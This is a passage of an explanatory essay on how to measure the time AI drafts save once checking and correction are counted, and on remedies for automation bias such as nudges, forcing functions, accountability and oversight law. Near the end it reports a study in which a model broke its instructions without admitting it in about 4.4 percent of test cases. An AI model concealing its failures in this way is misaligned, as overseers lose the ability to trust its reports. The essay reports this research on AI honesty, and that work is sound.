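METR's rough figures for AI-written pull requests give an example: T is 78 minutes, F is 42 and, because every pull request needed repair, p is 1. Assume that the reviewer finds every fault, so that d is also 1, and that prompting and waiting take 5 minutes and checking takes 10. The net saving is

78 − (5 + 10 + 42) = 21 minutes

If a colleague does the checking and fixing, the author spends 5 minutes and records a saving of 73 minutes, but the colleague spends 52. The net saving is still 21 minutes, less than a third of what the author recorded.

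The result depends heavily on the assumed numbers. If checking took more than 31 minutes instead of 10, AI would save no time. If the reviewer found only four in five faults, the time up to handover would fall from 57 minutes to about 49 because there would be less to fix, and AI would appear to save 29 minutes. But if each missed fault took up two hours of somebody's time later, the true saving would be only 5 minutes.

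*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) calls the first way of counting the stopwatch view and the second the ledger view. The title refers to Frank Gilbreth, an efficiency engineer who tried shaving with two razors at once. He saved 44 seconds but lost two minutes bandaging his throat.

People also make mistakes without AI, which the formula ignores. Lijo therefore compares the share of finished work that contains an error with and without AI, and divides the minutes saved per task by the extra errors per task. The result is the longest an error can take to correct before AI stops being worthwhile. In one of his examples, consultants did a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Those without AI took 37.7 minutes and were right 84.5 percent of the time. Those with GPT-4 and some instruction in prompting took 26.2 minutes and were right 60 percent of the time. They saved 11.5 minutes per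 task but made 0.245 more errors per task, so AI was worthwhile only if a wrong answer took less than 47 minutes to correct. This threshold is useful because employers rarely know L but can often judge whether it is above or below a given figure.

### Randomized tasks and screen recordings

T is hard to measure because people seldom do the same task twice. Becker and colleagues solved this on average by randomly assigning tasks to be done with or without AI. To see where the developers' time went, they also labelled 143 hours of screen recordings by hand, using 27 categories of activity. They could use only 84 of those hours after discarding recordings that were broken for more than a tenth of their length, showed a developer cheating, or differed from the developer's own time record by more than 20 percent.

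Their figures leave out the time spent reviewing the code but include the time developers spent fixing their code after review. In Lijo's reanalysis, those fixes averaged 14.9 minutes with AI and 9.7 without, a difference that could be due to chance.

A trial like this can't show which tasks AI helped with, because nobody knows how long each one would have taken the other way. Lijo calculates that the data are compatible with AI having helped on as few as 3 percent of the tasks or as many as 82 percent.

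The method of averaging also affects the result. Suppose AI doubles the time for a 10-minute task and cuts a 100-minute task to 60 minutes. The average of the two percentage changes is a 30 percent increase, but total time falls from 110 minutes to 80, a 27 percent decrease. In METR's trial, both methods show a slowdown, of 19 percent for the typical task and 24 percent in total hours. An employer who wants to know how many hours AI saves should use the total.

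### Expert estimates of time to fix

Asking an expert to estimate how long a repair would take requires much less effort than timing it. METR arrived at its 42 minutes this way. The estimate gives F without anyone finishing the repair, but it gives little information about c. An organisation could improve on this method by timing a few real repairs and comparing the times with the estimates.

### Edit distance

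Machine translation researchers often measure correction by how much the text changed, usually with the human-targeted translation edit rate (HTER). HTER is the smallest number of edits that turns the machine's version into the corrected one, divided by the number of words in the corrected text. If an editor changes "Total spending rose to £4 million in 2025" to "Total spending fell to £4 million in 2026", that is two edits in eight words, or an HTER of 25 percent.

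HTER is easy to calculate from two saved files, but it measures only how much of the text changed. If the office assistant spends half an hour checking an 800-word briefing and replaces one figure, the HTER is about 0.1 percent. Changing a department's name throughout with find-and-replace would take seconds but score far higher. *Translator2Vec* (2019) cites 2012 research that found HTER to be a limited measure of mental effort and recommended editing time instead.

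Vadehra, Saunders and colleagues (2025), in *Time Is Effort*, tested how well edits predict correction time. Eight professional editors corrected 5,789 English sentences, each in three versions, while survey software timed them. A statistical model based on sentence length and the number and type of edits explained only about a third of the variation in time. Its predictions were off by 16 seconds or more on average, when a typical sentence took about 30 seconds. Deciding whether a sentence needed any correction was one of the larger influences on how long the editors took.

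A low score can also mean that the editor missed errors. Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026), in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, had two groups correct French machine translations of abstracts about language technology. One group was made up of translators, linguists and translation students, and the other of researchers in the field, who mostly worked on their own papers. The translators' average HTER was 8 percent, and the researchers' was more than 10 points higher. On the abstracts that both groups edited, the translators left 131 of 358 machine errors untouched (37 percent), compared with 68 of 353 for the researchers (19 percent). The researchers also changed more text that was already correct, so some of their extra editing was unnecessary. The translators' group had only four people, so the result may not apply to translators in general, but it shows why an employer shouldn't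 take a low edit rate as proof of a good draft.

The problem is worse for drafts that nobody edits. Thirteen of the 337 texts in that study came back unchanged, and the edit rate is zero whether the editor read every line or none. A second person can audit a sample of unedited drafts to check for missed errors. By the standard statistical rule that Lijo uses, 23 error-free briefings in a row would show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than one in eight contains an error, which was the assistant's break-even point for checking. Where an error would waste a whole day and the break-even point is one in 75, the auditor would need 224 error-free briefings in a row. These numbers assume that the auditor catches every error.

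### Keystroke and review logs

Keystroke logs, such as those used in *Assessing Post-editing Effort in the English-Hindi Direction*, record the physical work of editing as it happens. They show mental effort only through pauses, and a long pause may be hard thinking, a phone call to confirm a figure or a coffee break. Researchers usually exclude times above a cut-off. Vadehra and colleagues dropped 334 corrections that took longer than 250 seconds, which may have removed some of the most difficult checks along with the interruptions.

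Review logs have a similar weakness, because a pull request that waited three days may have had ten minutes of anyone's attention.

A record of what the reviewer looked up is more informative. Lijo tested this by having a Claude model review nine figures in short briefs on company accounts, with the ability to look up one figure at a time. About 30 percent of the drafts contained a wrong figure. When the prompt gave the true rate, the reviewer always checked and no errors got through. When the prompt gave a rate of 3 percent, the reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5 percent of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. In all of those briefs, the reviewer had not looked up any figure that would have exposed the error.

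The experiment shows that such a log can distinguish a reviewer who didn't look from one who looked and missed the error, two problems that need different remedies. It provides no direct evidence about people, and keeping such a log on human reviewers would also be close surveillance.

### Time diaries and surveys of recipients

In a time diary, people write down what they are doing as they work. It can include work away from the keyboard, which logs miss, but people forget short checks and tire of filling it in. The main result of METR's first trial relies on a simple version, in which developers recorded how long each task took before and after review. METR now lists time-use studies among the methods it wants to explore.

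None of the methods so far measures the time a manager spends correcting a bad briefing someone else sent. Surveys of recipients can, but the workslop survey asked only about bad documents. A better survey would ask recipients how long they spent correcting the last three documents they received, whoever wrote them. Senders could separately record which ones involved AI, so that recipients don't have to guess.

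### Planted errors and tests of skill

A manager can estimate d, the share of errors that reviewers catch, by planting errors in a document. Timing the review isn't enough, because it doesn't show how many errors the reviewers missed. If the manager plants ten errors and the reviewers catch seven, d is about 0.7. If the same reviewers also found 14 real errors, there were probably about 20, and they missed about six. Before anyone uses the document, the manager must remove the planted errors that the reviewers didn't catch.

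This works only if the planted errors are about as hard to find as real ones. Lijo's AI reviewer caught 89 percent of the errors that put another company's figure in the draft, leaving a visible duplicate, but only 44 to 67 percent of the other kinds. The human checkers' catch rates in the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues varied even more between kinds of error.

A test should also count the correct statements that people wrongly change. Signal detection theory combines the two rates:

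sensitivity = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of correct statements changed)

Here z converts a proportion into a distance on the normal curve. A reviewer who catches 80 percent of errors and changes 10 percent of correct statements scores 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12. One who catches 90 percent of errors but changes 40 percent of correct statements scores 1.28 + 0.25 = 1.53. The second reviewer catches more errors but is worse at distinguishing them from correct statements.

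Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, use this measure to design a test in which job candidates do realistic tasks with a live AI assistant. A candidate may pass such a test by copying the AI's answer. Peh and colleagues call the success rate of the best effortless strategy the "AI floor". If copying works half the time, a question of middling difficulty for the candidate gives only a third as much information about their skill, so the test needs three times as many questions. The designers can estimate the floor beforehand by running the AI on the question repeatedly. Five failures in a row show only that the floor is below 45 percent, and it takes 29 to show that it is below 10 percent.

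Many familiar ways of making a task harder had no effect on the AI. It noticed conflicting figures in all 10 runs, and it corrected every error in a draft when it also had the source. The designers therefore insert errors into the AI's replies to test whether candidates check them. In some questions, they also switch the AI off after the candidate submits the work, then ask the candidate what is in it. They record time but don't score it, because a candidate who sends the AI's output unread will always be the fastest.

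Peh and colleagues are developing the test commercially and have tried it only on simulated candidates. One of 155 simulated copiers reached the passing standard. Nobody has yet shown that a high score predicts careful work in a job.

### Biases in who takes part and what they report

The developers in METR's first trial wrongly thought AI would save them time, and the economists and machine-learning specialists whom Becker and colleagues asked for forecasts made the same mistake. On average, the 34 economists expected AI to cut the developers' time by 39 percent, and the 54 machine-learning specialists expected a cut of 38 percent.

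Yet the developers predicted fairly well which tasks would take longer. Their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the times they later recorded, and those recorded times also showed the slowdown. People therefore seem better at reporting how long a task took than at comparing that with how long it would have taken without AI. A questionnaire should ask how many minutes a task took with AI, and researchers should compare the answers with times for other tasks done without it.

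Selection distorts even a well-run trial. Suppose that of 100 one-hour tasks, AI saves 10 percent of the time on 60 and 80 percent on the other 40. The overall saving is 38 percent. If developers keep the 40 out of the trial because they don't want to do them by hand, the trial will report 10 percent. METR's second trial lost both tasks and people this way. METR is considering shorter, better-paid experiments, as well as trials with fixed tasks. Fixed tasks would stop developers from choosing what to submit, but might not resemble their usual work. Assigning each person to work entirely with or without AI would also reduce the withholding of tasks, but would deter even more of the people who refuse to work without AI.

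Time per task is harder to measure when agents run in parallel. A developer might run three agents for an hour and give each one 20 minutes of attention. Timing every task from start to finish would count three hours of work in that hour. Counting only attention gives 20 minutes per task, but attention is hard to record when the developer switches between agents every few minutes. Dividing a week's working hours by the number of tasks finished avoids the double counting, but this works only if the tasks are similar from week to week.

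### What review costs in GDPval

OpenAI's benchmark *GDPval* estimates the human time that AI output requires across many kinds of office work. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) collected tasks from professionals in 44 occupations and had other experts compare AI output with the professionals' own work on 220 of them. The professionals reported needing an average of 404 minutes per task. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes, which makes it 90 times as fast, excluding the time a person spends reading the result.

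The researchers then added the human work. An expert needed 109 minutes to review a draft and preferred GPT-5's version to the human one 39 percent of the time. In their calculation, the expert redoes the whole task in the other 61 percent of cases:

4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

That saves 44 minutes, a speedup of 1.12. If the expert keeps asking for new drafts until one is good enough, the speedup is 1.39.

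| Model | Preferred to human work | Speedup, model time only | Speedup, one try | Speedup, repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 | 1.12 | 1.39 |

A figure below 1 means using the model takes longer than working without it. GPT-4o was the fastest model but wasted the most human time, because an expert would have to review eight drafts on average to find one worth keeping.

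These figures probably overstate how much repair the drafts need. A draft can be usable without being better than an expert's work. When other experts rated the GPT-5 drafts that had lost to an expert's work, they called only about 29 percent of them bad or catastrophic. If the expert redid only those drafts, about 18 percent of the total, the job would take roughly 185 minutes and the speedup would be about 2.2. The calculation also omits the time people spend reviewing human work.

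Other assumptions make the AI look better than it would in practice. The calculation assumes that the reviewer catches every error, and it leaves out the harm from catastrophic mistakes, which made up about 3 percent of the failures. The tasks also came with full instructions, which somebody has to write at work.

Newer models produce better drafts, but that alone can't eliminate the time spent on review. Lijo points out that if experts still spend 109 minutes reviewing each draft, even perfect output from GPT-5 would make the work only 3.6 times faster. The 109-minute figure is uncertain because it comes from graders who were seeing the task for the first time and comparing at least two pieces of work. Someone who set the task would probably need less time.

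### The Novelty Bottleneck

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) models how human effort grows with task size. Liang treats a task as a series of decisions, some of them novel, meaning the AI can't guess what the person wants. The person has to specify the novel decisions, check the output, correct errors and break the task into pieces. If each kind of work takes a fixed amount of effort per decision, a task twice as large needs twice as much human effort. A better AI reduces the effort per decision, but the total still grows in proportion to task size.

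Liang's simulations leave out the work of breaking up the task. The table applies their settings to a task with 1,000 decisions, 30 percent of them novel. One unit is the effort of specifying one decision.

| Human effort | Weaker AI | More capable AI |
|---|---|---|
| Specifying | 300 | 300 |
| Checking | 50 | 20 |
| Correcting | 490 | 39 |
| Total | 840 | 359 |

With the weaker AI, more than half of the human effort goes into correction, while with the more capable one, over 80 percent goes into explaining what the person wants. An organisation that tracked only correction would see a fall of more than 90 percent, even though total human effort had fallen by 57 percent. The time account avoids this mistake only if *a* includes the time spent writing instructions and finding background material.

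The model doesn't prove that human effort must grow this way. Liang describes the result as "essentially bookkeeping", because it follows directly from the assumptions, and the simulations use the same assumptions. Some of these assumptions often fail. One instruction, such as "follow last year's format", can settle hundreds of decisions. Automated tests can check a large program as easily as a small one. A more capable AI may correctly guess what a weaker one had to be told, which would also reduce the 300 units of specifying. To test the model, researchers would need to measure how novel a task is before anyone starts, and Liang offers no way to do that.

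### A small set of measures

An organisation doesn't need all of these instruments. A team could randomly sample its ordinary tasks for a few weeks at a time and record five measures as totals, without names.

| Measure | How to collect it | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Time to finish a task, with and without AI | A coin flip decides whether to use AI, and the author notes the minutes | Whether AI saves the author time |
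| Time spent instructing, checking and fixing | The author notes the three separately | Whether clearer sources or better drafts would save more |
| Share of AI drafts with an error | The author marks each draft when checking it | The model's true error rate, which finished documents hide |
| Recipient's time | The recipient notes the minutes spent on questions and repairs | Work that has moved to a colleague |
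| Errors in finished work | Someone audits a few documents, including unedited ones, without knowing which involved AI | Whether people are saving time by skipping checks |

The measures are most useful together. If authors' time falls while recipients' time rises, some of the time saved is work that has moved to the recipients. If checking time and audited errors both fall, the drafts have probably improved or become easier to check. If checking time falls but audited errors rise, people are probably checking too little.

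Small samples can reliably detect only large effects. Lijo estimates that METR's first trial, with 246 tasks, could reliably detect a change in time of about 25 percent, and that detecting a 10 percent change would take around 1,350 tasks. A team that samples 40 briefings should therefore ignore a difference of a few minutes between the two groups, and may need to pool its data with other teams to tell whether AI saves time.

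## What reduces over-trust, and what it costs in checking time

An employer can judge a remedy for over-trust by the same rule that tells a reader whether to check. If the remedy raises the share of errors a reader catches by Δd and adds Δc minutes to each check, it saves time overall when

p × Δd × (L − F) > Δc

Suppose one in five of an AI assistant's short briefings contains an error, and catching an error saves 50 minutes. Raising the catch rate from 80 to 90 percent then saves an average of 0.2 × 0.1 × 50 = 1 minute per briefing, so a remedy that adds two minutes of checking to each briefing takes more time than it saves. If an error would waste a whole working day, the same improvement saves more than nine minutes per briefing. Researchers usually report how a remedy affects errors but not how much time it takes.

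### A traffic light beside the diagnosis

The researchers who planted errors in ChatGPT's advice to physicians in Pakistan have since tested a remedy. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained planted errors. A randomly chosen group also saw a nudge, which is a design feature meant to steer people without restricting them. The nudge showed ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, then rated each recommendation with a number and a coloured light. The ratings were based on three language models from different families. According to the trial's registration, reproduced by Syfrah (2026), the light was red when the models' average confidence was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green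 when their average confidence was 100 percent, and orange in between.

Physicians with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Planted errors had lowered scores by 14 points in the earlier trial, so the nudge may have offset about half of that loss, though the two trials involved different physicians and different versions of ChatGPT.

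The 7.6 points are an average over all six cases. If the whole gain came from the three cases with flawed recommendations, accuracy on those rose by about 15 points. But a green light may also have made physicians more willing to accept sound advice, which is useful but doesn't reduce over-trust. Both registered outcomes are accuracy scores, so the result doesn't show how much time the nudge took.

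The light also gave physicians what was in effect a second opinion from other models, and this may have helped more than any change in their attention. It probably worked better in the study than it would in a clinic, because researchers invented the errors and there is no particular reason to expect other models to make the same ones. Other models may well share the errors ChatGPT makes by itself, and the light could then be green beside a wrong diagnosis.

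### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people think before they can continue. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation. Buçinca and colleagues applied it to AI advice in 2021. Participants chose which ingredient to replace in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates. Some had to choose before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some had to ask for it.

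When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people with a forcing step followed it 48 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for people who saw only the suggestion and an explanation. People with the forcing step found the right ingredient 27 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for the other group. People without any AI found it 49 percent of the time on the same questions, so forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the wrong advice. Over all the questions, including those where the AI was right, forcing made no difference to accuracy. The study did not include time among its performance measures.

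Ghosh and colleagues tested whether forcing questions help with longer work. They had 214 people review an AI system's plan and draft for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. One group first had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, another had to consider what would happen if a step changed, a third did both, and a control group did neither. People who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest flawed drafts, and people who considered changes accepted the most. Only the difference between those two groups was statistically significant, so neither type of question was clearly better than asking no questions.

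The paper's adjusted analysis reverses the order of all four groups and makes those who looked for assumptions significantly less accurate than the control group. It also shows people doing better on flawed drafts than on sound ones, the opposite of the raw figures. One possible explanation is that the analysis predicted wrong answers instead of right ones. Participants reported similar mental load in every group, but that doesn't show that they took similar time. They also rated the what-if questions as more helpful, although these had the worst results. *when are cognitive forcing functions interesting* (2022), a post on a statistics blog, had already urged caution about claims of a "small nudge, big effect" for such devices.

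In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 70 American physicians to diagnose written cases either before or after seeing an AI system's analysis, and timed them. Those who answered first scored 82 percent once they had seen the analysis, and those who saw it first scored 85 percent, but the difference could be due to chance. Answering first took 688 seconds per case, compared with 631 for seeing the AI's analysis first. That 57-second difference could also be due to chance, but it grew to a statistically significant 92 seconds when the researchers excluded six people who had not followed the instructions.

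A minute or so is short compared with the time it can take to consult AI. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* describes a trial in which GPT-4 raised 92 physicians' scores on treatment decisions by 6.5 points but added about two minutes per case. Everett and colleagues planted no errors, so their study doesn't show whether the extra minute protects against them.

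Having physicians answer first had a side effect, because they gave their answers to the AI, which was supposed to analyse the case independently. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48 percent of the time when the physician answered first, and 3 percent of the time when the AI did. Physicians may then mistake the AI repeating their answer for confirmation. People who want a real second opinion can write down their own answer and keep it out of the prompt.

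### Explanations that shorten the check

The maze experiments suggested that an explanation reduces over-trust when it makes checking easier. Written reasoning often doesn't make checking easier. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each, either alone or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output.

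| Output | AI's own accuracy | How often radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 25–31% |
| Diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 30% |
| Five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood | 65% (first on the list) | 63–80% |

Radiologists who saw the AI's step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, 12.2 percentage points better than those without AI and 7.2 points better than those who saw a bare diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists spot the AI's errors, but those who saw it followed wrong diagnoses about as often as the group with almost no explanation. Part of the gain must come from the AI being right more often when it reasoned step by step. The reasoning still had an advantage in an analysis that adjusted for this, but it had no significant advantage among cases where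 all three outputs were equally right or wrong.

The step-by-step output was also three times as long (189 words versus 63), which adds roughly half a minute of reading per case. The list of five was even longer and had the worst effect on over-trust. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of named options discourages people from thinking of others.

Explanations have also had discouraging results in other fields. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and online participants used AI advice to make decisions about tutoring. When the AI was wrong and gave only a label, tutors were wrong 66 percent of the time and online participants about 76 percent. Adding written reasoning increased over-reliance, while highlighting the relevant words made no notable difference. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, concludes that explanations do not consistently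 reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice.

### Paying people and holding them to account

In three of the film-question experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, some participants had ten cents at stake on each answer. The table shows the share of questions people answered correctly.

| Experiment | With AI, unpaid | With AI, paid | Without AI, unpaid | Without AI, paid |
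|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 17% | 28% | 33% |
| 3 | 11% | 16% | 28% | 27% |
| 4 | 7% | 14% | 27% | 27% |

Paying for correct answers helped people with AI in every experiment, partly because they asked for its advice less often when they had the choice. But paid participants with AI still did much worse than unpaid participants without it. Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether people looked answers up elsewhere, so nobody knows how much extra checking the ten-cent payment led to. An employer copying the scheme would also have to do the correction work of finding out which answers were right.

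Accountability is easier to introduce, and the early results were promising. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that students made fewer errors of omission and commission when they had to answer for their accuracy or their overall performance. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students did a simulated combat task, and those with a less reliable aid made more errors unless they were accountable. But in *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that imposing accountability on professional pilots made no significant difference, although pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more. People who feel responsible may be more careful to begin with, and an employer can't create that feeling just by telling staff they are accountable.

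In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, Liu and Wu (2026) studied 96 physicians in China. Each physician diagnosed ten cases, saw GPT-5.2's view and could then revise the diagnosis. The groups differed only in what the researchers told them about responsibility.

| Responsibility | Final diagnoses correct |
|---|---|
| No statement | 59.2% |
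| The physician is fully responsible | 59.6% |
| The physician and the AI's developers are equally responsible | 49.6% |
| A reminder of responsibility appears when physician and AI disagree | 71.7% |

Giving physicians full responsibility had no benefit, which is a problem for any organisation that relies on a signature as its safeguard. The reminder worked much better. Physicians who saw it agreed with the AI more often than the control group and changed more diagnoses, so it may have helped them accept good corrections more than it helped them resist bad ones. But greater agreement can't fully explain the result, because the group with shared responsibility agreed with the AI about as often and did worst. Each group had only 24 physicians, so the differences need to be replicated.

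Liu and Wu found that mental load was lower with the reminder, but they did not measure time. A reminder that depends on disagreement does not appear when the physician and the AI make the same mistake. It also cannot appear for the office assistant, who asks for a draft before forming a view.

### Marking doubtful passages and linking to sources

Highlighting doubtful passages could save time as well as catch errors, if the highlights are in the right places. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2025), Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues had 30 programmers correct AI-written code. Some saw highlights on the words the model had been least likely to generate, and others on the words a second model predicted a programmer would edit. The second kind led to faster work and more targeted edits, while the first was no better than no highlights. A model may assign a low probability to an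 unusual variable name even though nothing is wrong with it, so these probabilities can be a poor indicator of errors.

Spatharioti and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, tested coloured highlights on answers from an AI search tool. With the highlights, people spotted substantially more of the incorrect information, and most other measures of their behaviour hardly changed.

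Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) found that participants had difficulty telling when an AI system's stated confidence did not match its accuracy, and made worse decisions as a result. Telling participants about the mismatch helped them detect it, but they then rejected too much good advice, so their decisions did not improve.

Suppose three claims are wrong in the earlier example of a briefing with 30 claims, six of them marked. If two of the errors are among the six, a reader who checks only those finds both. If the marks are no better than chance, the reader does the same work, finds an average of 0.6 errors, and believes the other 24 claims are safe.

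Links to sources protect readers who open them but may mislead those who don't. In an experiment with 308 people, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues found that explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong AI answers, whereas sources reduced reliance on wrong ones (*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 2025). But Ding, Facciani and colleagues found that people trusted an answer more when it had citations, even random ones, and that trust fell among people who checked them (*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, 2025). How many readers check a source will depend on the effort, and checking a figure takes far less effort when the link goes to the right row of a budget table than when it goes to a 200-page budget.

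A model can also report what it left undone, such as the three figures that the agent in the earlier example could not find. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), OpenAI researchers trained a model to report separately where it had failed to follow its instructions, and rewarded that report only for honesty. Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions without admitting it in an average of 4.4 percent of cases. This rate doesn't measure how people use the confessions. A confession saves an office time only if people read it and can safely skip checking the work it doesn't mention. To judge whether that is safe for ordinary budget updates, they would need the rate for those updates as well as the average.

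### Who checks, and with how much time

An organisation can require senders to check AI output before passing it on. This gives the work to the person who can do it faster. In the briefing example, checking took the assistant 20 minutes and the manager 40. The Microsoft survey suggests that such a rule would be popular, but it did not test whether the rule reduces errors.

Fahn and Li point to evidence that people check less carefully when an algorithm has already done a first check, and a manager could do the same when the sender has. Suppose the sender catches 80 of every 100 errors. If the manager is equally careful, four get through. If the manager trusts the sender and catches half of the remaining errors, ten get through, which is still fewer than the 20 that would with no second check. A note on what the sender checked would let the manager spend the time on everything else.

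Reviewers also need enough time to follow a rule like this. The reviewer with 40 letters a day and 12 minutes for each would need 13 hours and 20 minutes to give every letter a proper 20-minute check. The company can pay for the extra five hours and 20 minutes, send fewer letters, or reserve the full check for letters where an error would do the most harm. More time makes a proper check possible but doesn't guarantee one, since wrong advice misled the pathology experts just as often when they were not rushed.

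### Planted errors and automatic tests

Planted errors can train reviewers as well as measure them. Bahner and colleagues found that people who saw an automated aid fail during training later checked it more. Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues (2007) found in *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* that short bursts of practice with many targets and immediate feedback helped people keep finding targets when they became rare again. The practice worked mainly by making people more willing to report a target, so it is likely to increase false alarms too.

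Planting errors can bring little benefit when real errors are very rare. Suppose a team checks 200 letters a week, two of which contain an error, and misses 30 percent of errors, as Wolfe's participants did when targets were that rare. If planted errors reduced the misses to 7 percent, the rate when half the images had a target, the team would catch 0.46 more errors a week. If creating, finding and removing the planted errors takes an hour a week, planting them saves time only when a missed error would take more than about two hours and ten minutes to deal with. This estimate is generous to planting errors, because a team would realistically plant them in far fewer than half of the letters.

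A test can replace part of the reading when someone can specify exactly what counts as correct. Fahn and Li argue that software teams can no longer review AI-written code line by line, and should put more effort into specifications, constraints and tests. In an office, a script could compare every figure in a briefing with the budget file. If the script takes three hours to write and saves 20 minutes of looking up figures per briefing, after nine briefings it will have saved as much time as it took to write.

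The script would miss a cut that the briefing failed to mention, and it couldn't check whether a correct figure supported the argument. METR's maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests, which shows how much a specification can leave out. The reader still has to check what the tests don't cover, and passed tests may make that feel unnecessary.

### Article 14 and Ben Green's objection

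The European Union's AI Act refers to automation bias by name. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it and "remain aware" of the tendency to rely on it too much. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

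High-risk uses include hiring and credit scoring, so an ordinary office briefing would normally fall outside these rules. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment has postponed the rules until 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

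Knowing that an aid can make mistakes does little on its own to prevent over-trust. The students with an aid in Skitka's flight experiment knew that it could be wrong, but only one resisted all six of its wrong instructions, and 23 percent followed all six.

For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, Article 14 generally requires two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. Skitka and her colleagues reported in 2000 that pairs in simulated flights were just as likely as individuals to miss unannounced events and follow wrong instructions. Those pairs worked side by side, however, and the result may not hold for people who check separately, since they can't rely on each other. The second check doubles the checking time.

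The legal scholar Ben Green (2022) makes a broader objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. Green reviewed 41 policies and argued that they depend on people knowing when to override an algorithm, which the evidence suggests people cannot reliably do. Green also argued that the policies do harm by making it easier for governments to adopt flawed algorithms, because a human overseer appears to guard against the flaws, and by shifting responsibility from agencies and developers to that overseer. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both the justification and the evidence to democratic review before adopting the algorithm.

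One reply is that oversight fails under particular conditions, which organisations can change. Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that overseers can be effective if they have the power to intervene, adequate knowledge of the situation, self-control and the right intentions. The reviewer with 12 minutes per letter can reject any letter but lacks the time to learn what is wrong with it. The law partly supports this reply, because Article 14 places duties on the designer and Article 26 on the employer, whereas many of the policies Green criticised relied on the overseer alone.

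The experiments support parts of both positions. A traffic light improved physicians' scores, so people can get better at overseeing AI, but telling physicians that they were fully responsible had no effect. Green's demand for evidence before adoption is therefore reasonable even for someone who accepts the reply. An agency could meet part of that demand by planting realistic errors in a trial run and recording how many its staff catch at the pace the job will require.
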